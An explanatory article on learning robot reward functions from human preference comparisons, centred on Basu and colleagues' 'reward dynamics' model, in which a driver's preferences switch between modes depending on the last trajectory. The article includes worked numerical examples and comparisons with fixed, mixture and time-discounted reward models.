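# Learning human preferences that change with a robot's past behaviour

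## Learning a reward function from a person's choices

Preference-based reward learning is a way to find out how a person wants a robot to behave. The robot shows the person examples of its behaviour, usually two at a time, and asks which one they prefer. From the answers, its software estimates a reward function, a rule that scores every piece of behaviour, and the robot then plans for a high score. Most of these methods assume that the person's reward function stays the same. That assumption looks wrong for a driver stuck behind a slow car. On an open road she leaves a wide gap and does not mind losing a few seconds. After some minutes behind a car doing half the limit, she starts to weigh speed above distance and pulls out into a space she would normally have let go. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) uses this example, offered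 as a familiar experience rather than a measurement, to argue that a single fixed reward cannot match what people want.

Suppose a researcher shows this driver two short clips, one in which the car overtakes into a tight gap and one in which it holds back, and asks which she prefers. She answers once on a calm morning and once just after the slow car. Her answers differ, and neither is a mistake. It matters exactly where the standard method goes wrong here, because the models that try to do better keep most of that method.

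### The standard method

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older way to learn a reward function. A person demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function under which that demonstration would be close to optimal. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a doctoral thesis that restates the 2019 model, describes two problems with this approach. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, and even people who can steer well may demonstrate something other than what they want. The thesis cites earlier research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. Comparing two clips requires no steering skill, but each choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, so the robot has to collect many answers and pool them.

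The person compares trajectories. A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions of the robot and the agents around it. For a car, this means the positions and speeds of all the cars nearby at each time step, and what each driver does next.

Scoring such a sequence directly would be hopeless, so a function φ first boils it down to a short list of numbers, the features φ(ξ). For driving these might be the car's speed, its heading, its distance to the nearest other car and its distance to the edge of the road. The method takes the features as known; in practice an expert often picks them. The reward is then a weighted sum:

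R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

The vector w holds one weight per feature, so learning the reward function means learning w. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend the simplicity of a weighted sum by arguing that the features themselves can be as complex as one likes. Doubling every weight leaves the person's ranking of trajectories unchanged, so Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) cap the length of w at 1 in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*.

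People do not always pick the option with the higher score, particularly when the two are close. The usual way to allow for this is the softmax choice model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two trajectories A and B:

P(A | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ_A)) / [exp(w·φ(ξ_A)) + exp(w·φ(ξ_B))]

Dividing top and bottom by the first exponential gives a simpler form:

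P(A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)

Only the difference in features matters. If the two rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If A scores 2 points higher, the person picks it 88% of the time, and at 5 points higher, more than 99%. The formula follows from Luce's choice axiom, and statisticians call the two-option case the Bradley–Terry model. Bıyık also multiplies the reward by a "rationality coefficient". At zero, the person chooses at random, and as the coefficient increases, they choose the higher-scored option more reliably. The model therefore allows for people contradicting themselves, but only by chance.

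The last ingredient is the belief, a probability distribution over possible values of w. After each answer the robot updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) · p(w)

The update multiplies the old probability of each candidate w by the probability that w gave to the person's answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

### One answer, worked through

For example, suppose a driver chooses between two clips of a car. Each clip has two features, speed and distance to the nearest car, measured on invented scales. In clip A the car overtakes, with speed 5 and distance 1. In clip B it holds back, with speed 2 and distance 3. Only two weight vectors are possible, one that puts most weight on speed and one that puts most weight on distance. The robot starts by treating them as equally likely, and then the driver picks A.

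| Candidate w (speed, distance) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance of choosing A | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from multiplying 0.50 by 0.88 and by 0.38, which gives 0.44 and 0.19, and then dividing each product by their sum. The answer doesn't rule out the candidate that puts more weight on distance, because a person with those weights would still pick A more than a third of the time.

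In real applications, the weight vectors span a continuous range. The logic of the update is the same, but the belief has no simple formula, so Biyik and colleagues represent it by a set of samples. They draw these with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region of possible weights in proportion to its probability.

### Where the fixed reward comes in

After n answers the belief is a long product:

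p(w | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ p(w) · p(a₁ | w) · p(a₂ | w) · … · p(aₙ | w)

Every factor uses the same w, which is the fixed-reward assumption. Bıyık justifies it by assuming that, given w, each answer depends only on the current question, not on earlier questions or anything the person has just watched or experienced. Because the order of the factors doesn't change their product, shuffling the driver's answers would produce the same belief, so any information in the order of events is lost.

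The driver picked clip A just after escaping from the slow car, and then picks clip B on the calm morning. A second update lowers the belief in the speed weights from 0.70 to 0.31 and raises the belief in the distance weights to 0.69. But neither set of weights fits well, since the speed weights give this pair of answers a probability of about 0.10 and the distance weights about 0.24. The probability would be 0.55 if she used the speed weights on the first occasion and the distance weights on the second.

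More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose the robot can choose any w, and the driver keeps picking A half of the time and B the other half because she prefers A in one situation and B in the other. A single w then fits her choices best when it scores the two clips equally, which wrongly implies that she has no preference between them in either situation.

Basu and colleagues describe the same failure with a merging car. Another driver pushes in front of the user's car, and when asked what her own car should do, the user chooses to slow down. Having to brake annoys her, so when a later question shows a similar situation, she prefers the trajectory that closes the gap and keeps the other driver out. A learner that fits one w to both answers treats the reversal as noise.

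A more flexible reward function does not solve this. In another part of the thesis, Bıyık replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which allows the score to be a curved and fairly arbitrary function of the features. Such a function can express that a driver likes both bold and timid overtaking better than something hesitant in between. But it still gives each trajectory one score, which implies that she ranks bold against timid the same way every time, apart from chance variation. The only solutions are to let the reward change or to expand the definition of a trajectory to include the events that came before the question.

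Methods for learning from choices still usually assume that the person's preferences stay fixed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps this assumption but lets the person's attention vary from one question to the next. People cannot watch everything at once, so each question in the model has a list of attention weights, one per feature. A weight of zero removes that feature from the answer's likelihood. The robot sets these weights by telling the person what to look at, for instance how close the arm comes to a bystander. The true preference weights, however, are a single vector w for all questions, and the robot's belief about w multiplies the likelihoods of all the answers. If a clip irritated someone enough to change what she wanted, the change would appear in this model only as noise or as an error in the estimate of w.

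Dennler and colleagues have people rank several robot behaviours per round, such as different ways for an arm to hand over an object. They use the rankings to update a belief over one weight vector, assuming that successive rankings are conditionally independent. This assumption fits a little awkwardly with the purpose of the work. The algorithm is designed to make the behaviours visibly improve from round to round, because users lose patience with a robot that does not seem to be learning. What users see can therefore affect how they feel about teaching the robot, but in the model it can't affect what they want from the robot.

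Two papers are too few to generalise from, and there are exceptions. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) defines a framework in which preferences may change over long-term interaction. Instead of learning weights from comparisons, it uses arguments that users give about the robot's options. Each argument has a strength, and the robot switches when another option has stronger support. Preferences change when someone adds an argument or when feedback alters an argument's strength. The framework assigns no probability to these changes, so it gives the robot no way to predict them.

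### Between people, with time, and with what has just happened

Answers to the same question can vary for different reasons, and it helps to ask what information would predict the variation.

Sometimes knowing who is answering is enough to explain why answers differ. Dennler and colleagues mention that one user may want an object handed over as fast as possible and another may prefer caution. Bıyık gives the example of a robot putting away a banana when the fruit shelf is full, the shelf for cooked meals has a little space, and the toy shelf has plenty. People will disagree about where the banana should go, and a robot that pools their answers into one reward function will probably satisfy none of them. The remedy is to learn a separate w for each person or, if nobody recorded who gave which answer, a mixture of several reward functions.

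In other cases, we need to know when the person answered. Tastes shift over months of living with a robot. Bıyık also points to a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry, for a reason, such as a late start, that has nothing to do with what the robot or the traffic did.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. Annotators judge a robot at household tasks such as folding shorts and write their own criteria in free text. The criteria change between rounds of training as the robot improves, and they tend to focus on whatever it is currently getting wrong. The robot's behaviour drives this change, even though it looks like change over time on a chart. The annotators' preferences may not have changed at all. An annotator could have cared about a neat final fold from the start but had no reason to mention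 it while the robot was still dropping the shorts.

A person's answers can also vary with what has just happened, which is the subject from here on. Predicting this variation requires knowing the most recent behaviour, such as the slow car or the driver who pushed in. Her answers can flip within minutes and flip back again, so neither who she is nor the date explains the changes. The robot's own actions are also part of what she has just experienced, so the robot can cause the change it is trying to learn.

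The central attempt to model how a robot's past behaviour changes a person's preferences is a 2019 paper by Basu and colleagues. Their model gives each person several reward functions, one for each unobserved state of mind, such as calm or rushed. They learn these functions together with how the latest trajectory moves the person between states. They call the combination "reward dynamics", and they tested it on simulated drivers and then with ten people.

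## A model of preferences that switch with what the person has just seen

Basu and colleagues keep the weighted sum of features and the softmax choice model, and add a preference mode. The mode is the person's current, unobserved state of mind, and it determines which reward function she uses. The rest of the model describes how likely she is to be in each mode.

Suppose the driver behind the slow car has two modes, calm and rushed, and each trajectory has two features, speed and closeness to other cars. Closeness replaces the distance used in the earlier example, so a larger second number now means a nearer car. All the numbers are invented.

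### One reward function per mode

The designer chooses the number of modes, k, in advance. Each mode m has its own weight vector w_m, so the reward depends on the mode as well as the trajectory:

R_m(ξ) = w_m·φ(ξ)

Within a mode, the driver chooses by the softmax choice model, with w_m in place of w.

Let w_calm = (0.3, −0.9) and w_rushed = (0.9, −0.3). In both modes she likes speed and dislikes having other cars close by, but she cares more about speed when rushed and more about closeness when calm. Suppose she can either overtake, with features (2.0, 1.5), or yield, with features (0.5, 0.5). When she is calm, overtaking scores −0.75 and yielding −0.30, so she overtakes 39% of the time. When she is rushed, the scores are 1.35 and 0.30, and she overtakes 74% of the time.

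"Calm" and "rushed" are just labels for two sets of weights. She is always in exactly one of the two modes, and because the robot cannot observe which, it assigns a probability to each.

A mode lasts for a whole trajectory. If another car cuts in halfway through, the driver's preferences in the model can change only when the next trajectory starts. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019), a dissertation that includes the same model, describes the trajectory as a small segment over which the person's preference is stable. The designer therefore has to choose trajectories short enough that the person's preferences rarely change during one, but long enough to include events that might change them.

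Earlier models of drivers also used hidden states of this kind. In one that Basu and colleagues discuss, the hidden state could differ between drivers but stayed constant over the trajectory. In another, it could change, but the researchers used it to recognise which manoeuvre from a predefined list a driver was about to make and did not learn a reward function.

Some evidence suggests that one driving style does not suit a person in every situation. In Basu's simulator study, 15 people completed four driving tasks and later rated three styles for each task: their own (without being told it was theirs), a more aggressive one and a more defensive one. The gap between the style they drove and the style they preferred depended significantly on the task. But the tasks were different driving situations, which a single reward function can in principle handle through its features. The study doesn't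 show that people answer the same question differently after different experiences, which is what the modes are meant to model.

### Why a cut-in makes the driver rushed

Something has to connect the last trajectory to the next mode. Basu and colleagues use a mode-utility function, a score of the last trajectory for each mode:

U_m(ξ) = β_m·φ(ξ)

The higher a mode's score, the likelier the person is to enter it. If no change of mode is naturally likelier than any other, the probability of entering mode m is the softmax of these scores:

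P(next mode is m | ξ) = exp(β_m·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β_m'·φ(ξ))

The sum in the denominator runs over all modes m'. The formula has the same form as the softmax choice model, with modes in place of trajectories.

Suppose the driver has β_calm = (0.6, −0.6) and β_rushed = (−0.6, 0.6). A car cuts in front of her and then drives slowly, so she is slow and close to it, with features (0.2, 2.0). The calm score is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 2.0 = −1.08, and the rushed score is +1.08. The difference is 2.16, so she is rushed with probability 0.90. On a smooth stretch of road, with features (1.5, 0.5), the calm score is 0.6 and the rushed score is −0.6, so the probability that she is rushed falls to 0.23.

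The robot predicts whether she will then overtake or yield by weighting the probabilities of her choices in each mode by the probability of that mode. After the cut-in, this gives 0.90 × 0.74 + 0.10 × 0.39, or about 0.70.

| Last trajectory | Features | Calm score | Rushed score | Chance that she is rushed | Chance that she prefers overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | (0.2, 2.0) | −1.08 | 1.08 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
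| Smooth stretch | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The question is the same in both rows, but she probably overtakes after the cut-in and is slightly more likely to yield after the smooth stretch. Her choices vary less than her mode, because even a rushed driver in this example yields about a quarter of the time.

Basu and colleagues justify the mode-utility by imagining how a driver might reason. Someone cuts off a calm driver, who thinks that if she had been aggressive, she would have kept closer to the car in front and left no room for the other driver. Aggression looks like the better policy in hindsight, so she may become aggressive. The transition is probabilistic because she may also stay calm.

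The formula does not quite match this story about regret, though the story is plausible. The driver in the story compares what happened with what would have happened if she had driven differently. The formula scores only the trajectory that took place, once with each mode's weights, so the regret has to be built into those weights. In the example, β_rushed has a positive weight on closeness, which means that having a car close to her bumper tends to make the driver rushed. She still dislikes the closeness when she is rushed, since w_rushed has a negative weight on it.

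A simpler model could drop β and use the rewards as mode-utilities, so that the driver is more likely to enter the mode that gives the last trajectory a higher reward. That would halve the number of weights, but it gives a strange result in this example. The cut-in earns −1.74 under the calm reward and −0.42 under the rushed one, which makes her rushed with probability 0.79. The smooth stretch earns 0 and 1.2, which makes her rushed with probability 0.77. A pleasant, fast stretch of road would then put her in a hurry almost as reliably as a cut-in, because a rushed driver values speed more. It makes sense to use separate weights for what a person wants in a mood and what puts her in that mood, because these are different things.

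With two modes, the probability of each depends only on the difference between their scores. If mode 1 is calm and α = β_1 − β_2, the probability of becoming calm is 1 / (1 + exp(−α·φ(ξ))). Here α is (1.2, −1.2), so speed raises this probability and closeness lowers it.

The scale of the features matters more here than it did for rewards. Bıyık caps the length of each β_m at 1, as he does for each w_m. In the choice model, a larger rationality coefficient can make up for short weights, but the transition formula has no such coefficient. If the designer had measured both features in units ten times as large, the cut-in would be (0.02, 0.2), and the driver in the example would be rushed with probability 0.55 instead of 0.90. No weights within the cap could raise that probability above 0.60. An unlucky choice of units could therefore make everyone appear to react only weakly to what they have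 just seen.

### The transition prior

In the model so far, the driver's next mode does not depend on her current one. That seems too simple, since angry people tend to stay angry for a while, and some changes of mode are bigger than others. Basu and colleagues give the example of three modes, defensive, neutral and offensive, where a defensive driver is more likely to become neutral than to switch directly to offensive.

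They handle this with the transition prior, a matrix G that the designer sets before seeing any behaviour. It has one row for each current mode and one column for each next mode, and each row adds up to one. The full transition formula multiplies the softmax by the matching entry of G:

P(m → m' | ξ) = (1/Z) · [exp(β_m'·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β_m''·φ(ξ))] · G(m, m')

Multiplying by G means that the results no longer add up to one, and Z rescales them so that they do. The denominator of the softmax is the same for every next mode, so it cancels in the rescaling and leaves a simpler expression:

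P(m → m' | ξ) = G(m, m') exp(β_m'·φ(ξ)) / Σ G(m, m'') exp(β_m''·φ(ξ))

With two modes, the odds that the driver is rushed next rather than calm are the odds from her row of G multiplied by exp(U_rushed − U_calm). For the cut-in, this second factor is exp(2.16), or about 8.7. If a trajectory scores the same in both modes, the factor is 1 and the odds depend only on G.

Suppose that G gives the driver a 0.8 chance of staying in her current mode and a 0.2 chance of leaving it. A calm driver then starts with odds of 0.25 of becoming rushed. The cut-in multiplies these odds by 8.7 to give about 2.2, a probability of 0.68. A driver who was already rushed starts with odds of 4 of staying rushed, and the cut-in raises her probability to 0.97. If the driver sees the smooth stretch instead, the probability of being rushed is 0.07 for the calm driver and 0.55 for the rushed one, so a rushed driver is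 still slightly more likely than not to be rushed after one smooth stretch.

Basu and colleagues describe three choices of G. In a uniform G, every entry is 1/k, and only the last trajectory affects the next mode. They recommend a uniform G for modes with no natural order, such as cooperative and competitive.

If G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the person never leaves her first mode. The formula multiplies every other mode's score by zero, whatever trajectory she sees. A single zero anywhere in G likewise rules out the corresponding change, while a small entry only makes it unlikely, so a designer who is unsure should probably avoid zeros.

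A band matrix has non-zero entries only on and near the diagonal, which suits modes that form a sequence. The defensive driver can reach the offensive mode only through neutral. Suppose some maddening trajectory scores −1 for defensive, 0 for neutral and 1 for offensive. Under a uniform G, one such trajectory makes her offensive with probability 0.67. Under a band matrix that treats all permitted changes as equally likely, one trajectory moves her to neutral with probability 0.73 and cannot make her offensive. A second one leaves her offensive with probability 0.49, so the band matrix crudely models a driver who loses patience gradually.

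The designer could put any probabilities in G, but Basu and colleagues simplify it before learning from answers. In their version, the designer chooses only which changes are possible, and they give all possible changes from a given mode the same prior probability. The transition probability then becomes a plain softmax over the modes the person can reach. Their implementation has two modes and a uniform G.

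The person's reward dynamics are the pair (w, β), where w holds the reward weights of all the modes and β holds the weights that govern changes between them. The robot estimates both from the person's answers to chained questions. With five features and two modes, that is 20 numbers, or 15 if one estimates α in place of the two β vectors, compared with five for a fixed reward. G is not part of the definition, so the robot does not learn it. This is a limitation because two people may react to cut-ins in the same way while one of them calms down much more slowly, and a shared G cannot capture that difference. β·φ(ξ) also has no constant term unless the designer adds a feature that never changes, so modelling a driver who is rushed four-fifths of the time, whatever happens on the road, would require a G that reflects it.

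Basu and colleagues cite psychiatric research on mood to support using a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. In *Applications of time-series analysis to mood fluctuations in bipolar disorder*, Holmes, Bonsall and colleagues (2016) followed 14 patients who filled in a daily depression questionnaire for four weeks before and four weeks after a course of therapy. They sorted the scores into three bands: zero, above zero but below nine, and nine or above. They then estimated each patient's probabilities of moving between bands from one day to the next, which form a three-by-three matrix of the same kind as G.

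The resemblance is limited. Holmes and colleagues estimated each patient's matrix from that patient's own scores, whereas a designer chooses G. They could also observe the states, at least through a questionnaire. Their matrix has no input for what happened to the patient during the day, so it doesn't support the mode-utility, the more original part of the model. A mood that lasts for days in someone with bipolar disorder also has little in common with irritation at a merging car.

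### The mode at the start

The transition formula needs a starting mode, but the robot doesn't know which mode the driver is in when the first trajectory begins, so it needs a probability for each. Basu and colleagues point out that equal probabilities, though they seem neutral, can contradict G. If G makes a mode very hard to enter from anywhere, the driver is unlikely to start in it.

They therefore draw the initial mode from G's stationary distribution, the mode probabilities that stay the same after a step of the chain. Under most choices of G, these are also the shares of time the person would spend in each mode in the long run if G alone governed the changes. Suppose a calm driver becomes rushed with probability 0.1 at each step and a rushed driver calms down with probability 0.5. When five-sixths of drivers are calm, as many become rushed as calm down, so the robot should start with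 a probability of 0.83 on calm rather than 0.50. For the three-mode band matrix above, the stationary distribution is 2/7 defensive, 3/7 neutral and 2/7 offensive, because the driver can enter the neutral mode from either side.

Holmes and colleagues calculated the same quantity from their matrices to measure how much time each patient would spend in each band. By that measure, 11 of the 14 patients spent less time in the most depressed band after the therapy.

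G can have more than one stationary distribution. If G is the identity matrix, for example, nobody ever changes mode, so every distribution is stationary. Basu and colleagues let the designer choose a distribution based on knowledge of the domain, and Basu suggests equal probabilities as one option.

The stationary distribution also depends only on G, which amounts to assuming that every trajectory before the first one scored the same in all modes. This isn't true of real traffic, and if most of a driver's journeys are slow and crowded, she will be rushed more often than G implies and the robot will start out too confident that she is calm. How much this matters depends on G. Under a uniform G, the first trajectory alone determines the probabilities of her next mode, and Basu notes that the probability of the person's answers then does not depend on the initial mode.

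### How far back the history goes

Basu and colleagues describe the model's memory in two ways. When they introduce the transition formula, they say that the next mode depends on the last trajectory and the previous mode. Elsewhere they assume that it depends only on the person's current experience. The two descriptions agree when G is uniform, because its rows are then identical and the previous mode drops out of the formula. Their implementation follows the second description.

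The table below illustrates this with a sequence of events. The driver is equally likely to be calm or rushed at the start, and the sequence ends with a smooth stretch of road. The robot has not seen any of her answers.

| What she has been through | Chance that she is rushed, uniform G | Chance that she is rushed, 0.8 chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth stretch | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| One cut-in, then a smooth stretch | 0.23 | 0.46 |
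| Ten cut-ins, then a smooth stretch | 0.23 | 0.53 |

Under a uniform G, ten cut-ins no longer have any effect after one smooth stretch. With the stickier G they still have an effect, but only through the mode. If the robot knew for certain that the driver was rushed before the smooth stretch, also knowing that ten cars had cut her off would not change its prediction. The effect of the starting mode also fades quickly. Each smooth stretch reduces the difference between a driver who started out rushed and one who started out calm to about 48% of what it was, so about 5% remains after four stretches.

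This fits awkwardly with the example that motivates the model, in which the driver loses patience over several minutes behind a slow car. If each trajectory lasts a few seconds, she sees dozens of them in that time, and under a uniform G the last has the same effect as the first, so her frustration cannot build up. A sticky or banded G lets it build a little, up to a ceiling. Some later models store more of the past than a single mode.

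The psychiatric data also suggest that one step of memory may not be enough. Besides the Markov chains, Holmes and colleagues fitted several models to the patients' pooled scores, some using only the previous day's score and others using the previous two days' scores. They selected a two-day model for both the pre-therapy and post-therapy scores. This result provides little evidence about how long a driver stays annoyed, because it concerns depression over days, but it weakens the citation as support for a one-step memory.

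### Whose behaviour changes the driver

Basu and colleagues attribute changes of preference to the other agents. In their account, a change in how other drivers behave changes what the user wants, and therefore how her car should drive. The mathematics is less specific, because the mode-utility scores the whole trajectory and its features depend on the user's own car as well as the cars around it. Bıyık adds in a footnote that one could treat the other agents as part of the environment and include all information about them in its state.

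In Basu's version, the person scores the trajectory of their own car using seven features of that car's states. Six depend only on the car and the road: its distance from the lane centre, its distance from the road edges, its alignment with the road, its speed, whether it keeps to the right-hand lane and whether it is reversing. The seventh is its distance to other cars.

A cut-in therefore affects the model only by changing measurements such as speed and distance. If the user's own car had gradually approached a slow lorry until the gap and speed were the same as after the cut-in, the features would again be (0.2, 2.0), and she would again be rushed with probability 0.90. Many people would react differently to the two events, because another driver is to blame for the cut-in. The model could represent blame only if the designer added a feature for it, such as how much of the lost gap the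 other driver caused.

The formula also quantifies the effect of the robot's own driving. In the running example with a uniform G, if the car overtakes, with features (2.0, 1.5), the driver is rushed in the next trajectory with probability 0.35. If the car yields, with features (0.5, 0.5), the two modes score the same and the probability is 0.50.

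## How this differs from a fixed reward, a mixture of rewards and a reward that drifts with time

With five features, a fixed reward has five numbers to learn and the two-mode model has 15. The extra ten are justified only if simpler models predict the same answers less well. In the running example, the driver chooses to overtake with probability 0.70 after a cut-in and 0.47 after a smooth stretch, so we can judge a simpler model by how close it gets to these two figures.

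### One reward for both situations

A fixed reward has to give the same probability in both cases, because overtaking and yielding have the same features whatever happened beforehand. If half of the driver's answers follow a cut-in and half follow a smooth stretch, the best-fitting probability is the share of all answers in which she overtakes, about 0.59. Weights of (0.6, −0.55) would produce this probability. They lie almost midway between her calm weights, (0.3, −0.9), and her rushed ones, (0.9, −0.3), and describe a driver who always slightly prefers to overtake, which doesn't match her in either state.

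Log loss is the usual measure of how much this hurts prediction. It is the average, over all answers, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693 nats per answer, the fixed reward scores 0.678, and a model that uses the correct probabilities of 0.70 and 0.47 scores 0.649. The fixed reward is therefore about 0.03 nats per answer worse than the correct model.

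That is very little. Over 100 answers it typically adds up to a likelihood ratio of about 17 in favour of the correct model, which is decent evidence, but only for a researcher who has already thought of that model. A researcher who considers only the fixed reward will find that it predicts 59% of her answers, when the best possible figure is 62%. The wrong predictions won't seem suspicious either, because the softmax choice model allows for people contradicting themselves. A researcher who suspected the cut-ins could sort the answers by what came before them, but would need about 65 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

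The loss is small partly because this driver is inconsistent within each mode. If her rationality coefficient were 5 instead of 1, she would overtake 10% of the time when calm and 99% when rushed. Her overall probability of overtaking would be 0.90 after a cut-in and 0.30 after a smooth stretch, but the best fixed reward would still predict about 0.60 for both. It would now lose 0.20 nats per answer and predict 60% of her answers correctly, compared with 80% for the correct model. A fixed reward loses the most accuracy with people who choose consistently within each mode and switch modes often.

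The fitted reward also depends on which situations the robot asked about. If only one answer in ten follows a cut-in, the overall share falls to 0.49, and the learned reward favours yielding. Two robots could question the same driver, one in heavy traffic and one on quiet roads, and learn opposite preferences. Asking more questions under the same conditions would make each robot more confident without resolving the disagreement.

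### A mixture without transitions

When one reward function is not enough, a robot can learn several without modelling when each applies. Bıyık does this in another part of his thesis, using a mixture of M reward functions in which function m accounts for an unknown share π_m of the answers. The robot learns the reward functions' weights and the shares together.

It learns them from rankings. The person sees several trajectories and puts them in order, and the model treats this as a series of softmax choices. She picks her favourite, then her favourite of those that remain, and so on until none are left. If ξ₁ is her first choice, ξ₂ her second and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is:

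P(ranking) = Σ_m π_m · Π_j [exp(R_m(ξ_j)) / Σ_{i≥j} exp(R_m(ξ_i))]

The sum over reward functions sits outside the product, so a single reward function generates the entire ranking, and the choices within it together give information about the mixture. If a person ranks all the fast trajectories above all the cautious ones, her choices fit one reward function much better than another. A single comparison can't show this pattern, and Bıyık asks for rankings because pairwise answers are not always enough to separate the reward functions.

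A simulation with 100 pairs of "experts" tested whether the second reward function was necessary. Each expert had randomly drawn weights, and each pair had a randomly drawn split of the work. Each pair answered 15 questions, ranking six randomly chosen trajectories each time. The error of a model with two reward functions fell as the rankings came in. For a model with one reward function, the median error stayed roughly flat, and the mean error rose unsteadily because of pairs whose two experts had very different preferences.

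This shows that more data does not fix the one-reward model, but the comparison favoured the two-reward model. The simulated experts followed the two-reward model exactly. Error was measured as the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones, and one set of weights cannot match two different targets. A model can do badly on this measure and still predict choices tolerably, as the fixed reward does in the cut-in example.

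The mixture does no better than the fixed reward in that example. For a question with two options, its prediction is an average of the two modes' predictions, weighted by their shares. Over equal numbers of cut-ins and smooth stretches, the driver is rushed 56% of the time, so the mixture gives a probability of 0.56 × 0.74 + 0.44 × 0.39, or about 0.59, that she will overtake. Because the shares are constant, the robot would make this prediction after every event, even if it knew both of her reward functions exactly. Just after a cut-in, it would give her a 56% chance of being rushed, but the true chance is 90%.

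A mixture of rewards gives each mode a constant share. Reward dynamics replaces that share with a probability that depends on the last trajectory. With two modes and a uniform G, setting α to zero removes this dependence, and the model becomes a mixture with equal shares.

Sometimes a constant share is the right assumption. In one of Bıyık's user studies, 24 people ranked the flights of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, they received an instruction, drawn at random with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, to prefer either a soft landing or as long a flight as possible. The learning software did not have access to the instruction. In the other study, 26 people worked in pairs, and the software had no record of which member of a pair had ranked the robot's attempts to shelve a banana. Since chance decided which preference applied, no model of transitions could have predicted it. Bıyık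 also prefers the plain mixture for this problem because it avoids assumptions about how modes follow one another. That reason is sensible when the designer doesn't know what triggers a change, but less so when the cause is visible on the road.

### Forgetting old answers

A different approach uses a single reward function that changes over time. The robot gives recent answers more weight than old ones, so its estimate follows the person's current preferences, but it does not model why they changed.

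*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) applies this idea to comparisons of robot trajectories. In a bandit problem, every choice brings both a reward and some information, so here the robot tries to show people behaviour they will like while it is still finding out what that is. After round t, it picks the weights that maximise a discounted log-likelihood, less a small penalty for long weight vectors:

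Σ_{s≤t} γ^(t−s) · log P(a_s | w)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 1, all answers count equally, as in the standard method. If γ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight in about 14 rounds, and all past answers together never carry more weight than 20 new ones.

The method has a guaranteed limit on its regret, which is the total of how far each question falls short of the best one available. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is at most proportional to B_T·√(dT), where d is the number of features and B_T is the number of times the person's weights change. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero if the number of changes grows more slowly than √T, which is plausible for someone whose tastes change a few times a year. If a driver's mode flips every few trajectories, the number of changes grows in proportion to T, and the bound guarantees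 nothing because it exceeds the worst possible regret. The proof relies on the weights staying the same for long periods. At γ = 0.95, they must have been constant for about 60 rounds before the proof gives any useful information about the estimate.

Discounting works well in simulations that suit these assumptions. In three simulated tasks (driving, throwing a ball into a basket, and carrying an object over a laptop), a simulated user's weights moved from one random setting to another in nine small steps, 30 rounds apart, and then stayed constant for 120 rounds. Discounting followed the changes faster than six methods that did not discount. In the driving task, it also recovered from two abrupt changes, at rounds 100 and 200, to which the other methods adapted poorly. When the weights never changed, in the laptop task, it learned about as fast as the best of the other methods.

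A test with a real robot arm is harder to interpret. Nine men compared ways of carrying an object over a laptop, and halfway through the experimenters put a wine glass on the table. Participants said that the behaviour learned with discounting matched their wishes better than that learned by the strongest of the other methods. The researchers describe this as a change of preference caused by the surroundings. But the robot's four features were the height of its hand, its distance from the laptop and from the user, and the length of the movement. None measured the distance to the glass. A man who had always wanted robots to keep away from glasses would have answered differently once the glass appeared, and the model could only represent this by changing its weights. With a feature for the glass, a fixed reward might have explained the same answers.

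In the same study, ten people answered questions about the ball-throwing task. The researchers expected the participants' preferences to change as they got used to the robot. The participants preferred the result of discounting. They also answered faster over time, which the researchers take as a sign of adaptation, but people get faster at most repetitive tasks even when their preferences don't change.

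Language models have a version of this problem too, because companies train them on comparisons that people made over months or years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without first fitting a separate reward function, and multiplies the loss for each pair by a power of γ that depends on the pair's age. Its theory limits the total distance the true weights travel (the "variation budget") instead of the number of changes. This allows a sudden jump, but the theory assumes the budget is known and every time step has some data. The error bound grows with the square root of the budget and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. If preferences keep flipping, the budget grows as fast as the data, so this bound becomes useless as well.

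Son and colleagues simulated drift in their experiments. In one, they labelled 10,000 comparisons using one reward model up to a certain date and another after it. Ordinary training did worst when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, because it had few examples of the new preferences. In such conditions, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20% across two datasets, and it matched ordinary training when preferences stayed the same. In a smaller synthetic test, they tried a sliding window, which discards every answer older than a fixed age. It reached similar accuracy but took more training steps, which they attribute to discarding old data that was still of some use.

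Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, infer preferences from behaviour instead of answers. Their robot applies inverse reinforcement learning to a short window of a human teammate's actions and uses the result to update its belief about the person's reward. If two successive beliefs differ sharply, the robot flags a change of intent, but it can do this only after the person has acted on the new intent. The approach allows for both slow drift and sudden switches, and in a simulated environment it helped a robot teammate improve the team's performance.

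### What forgetting does in the cut-in example

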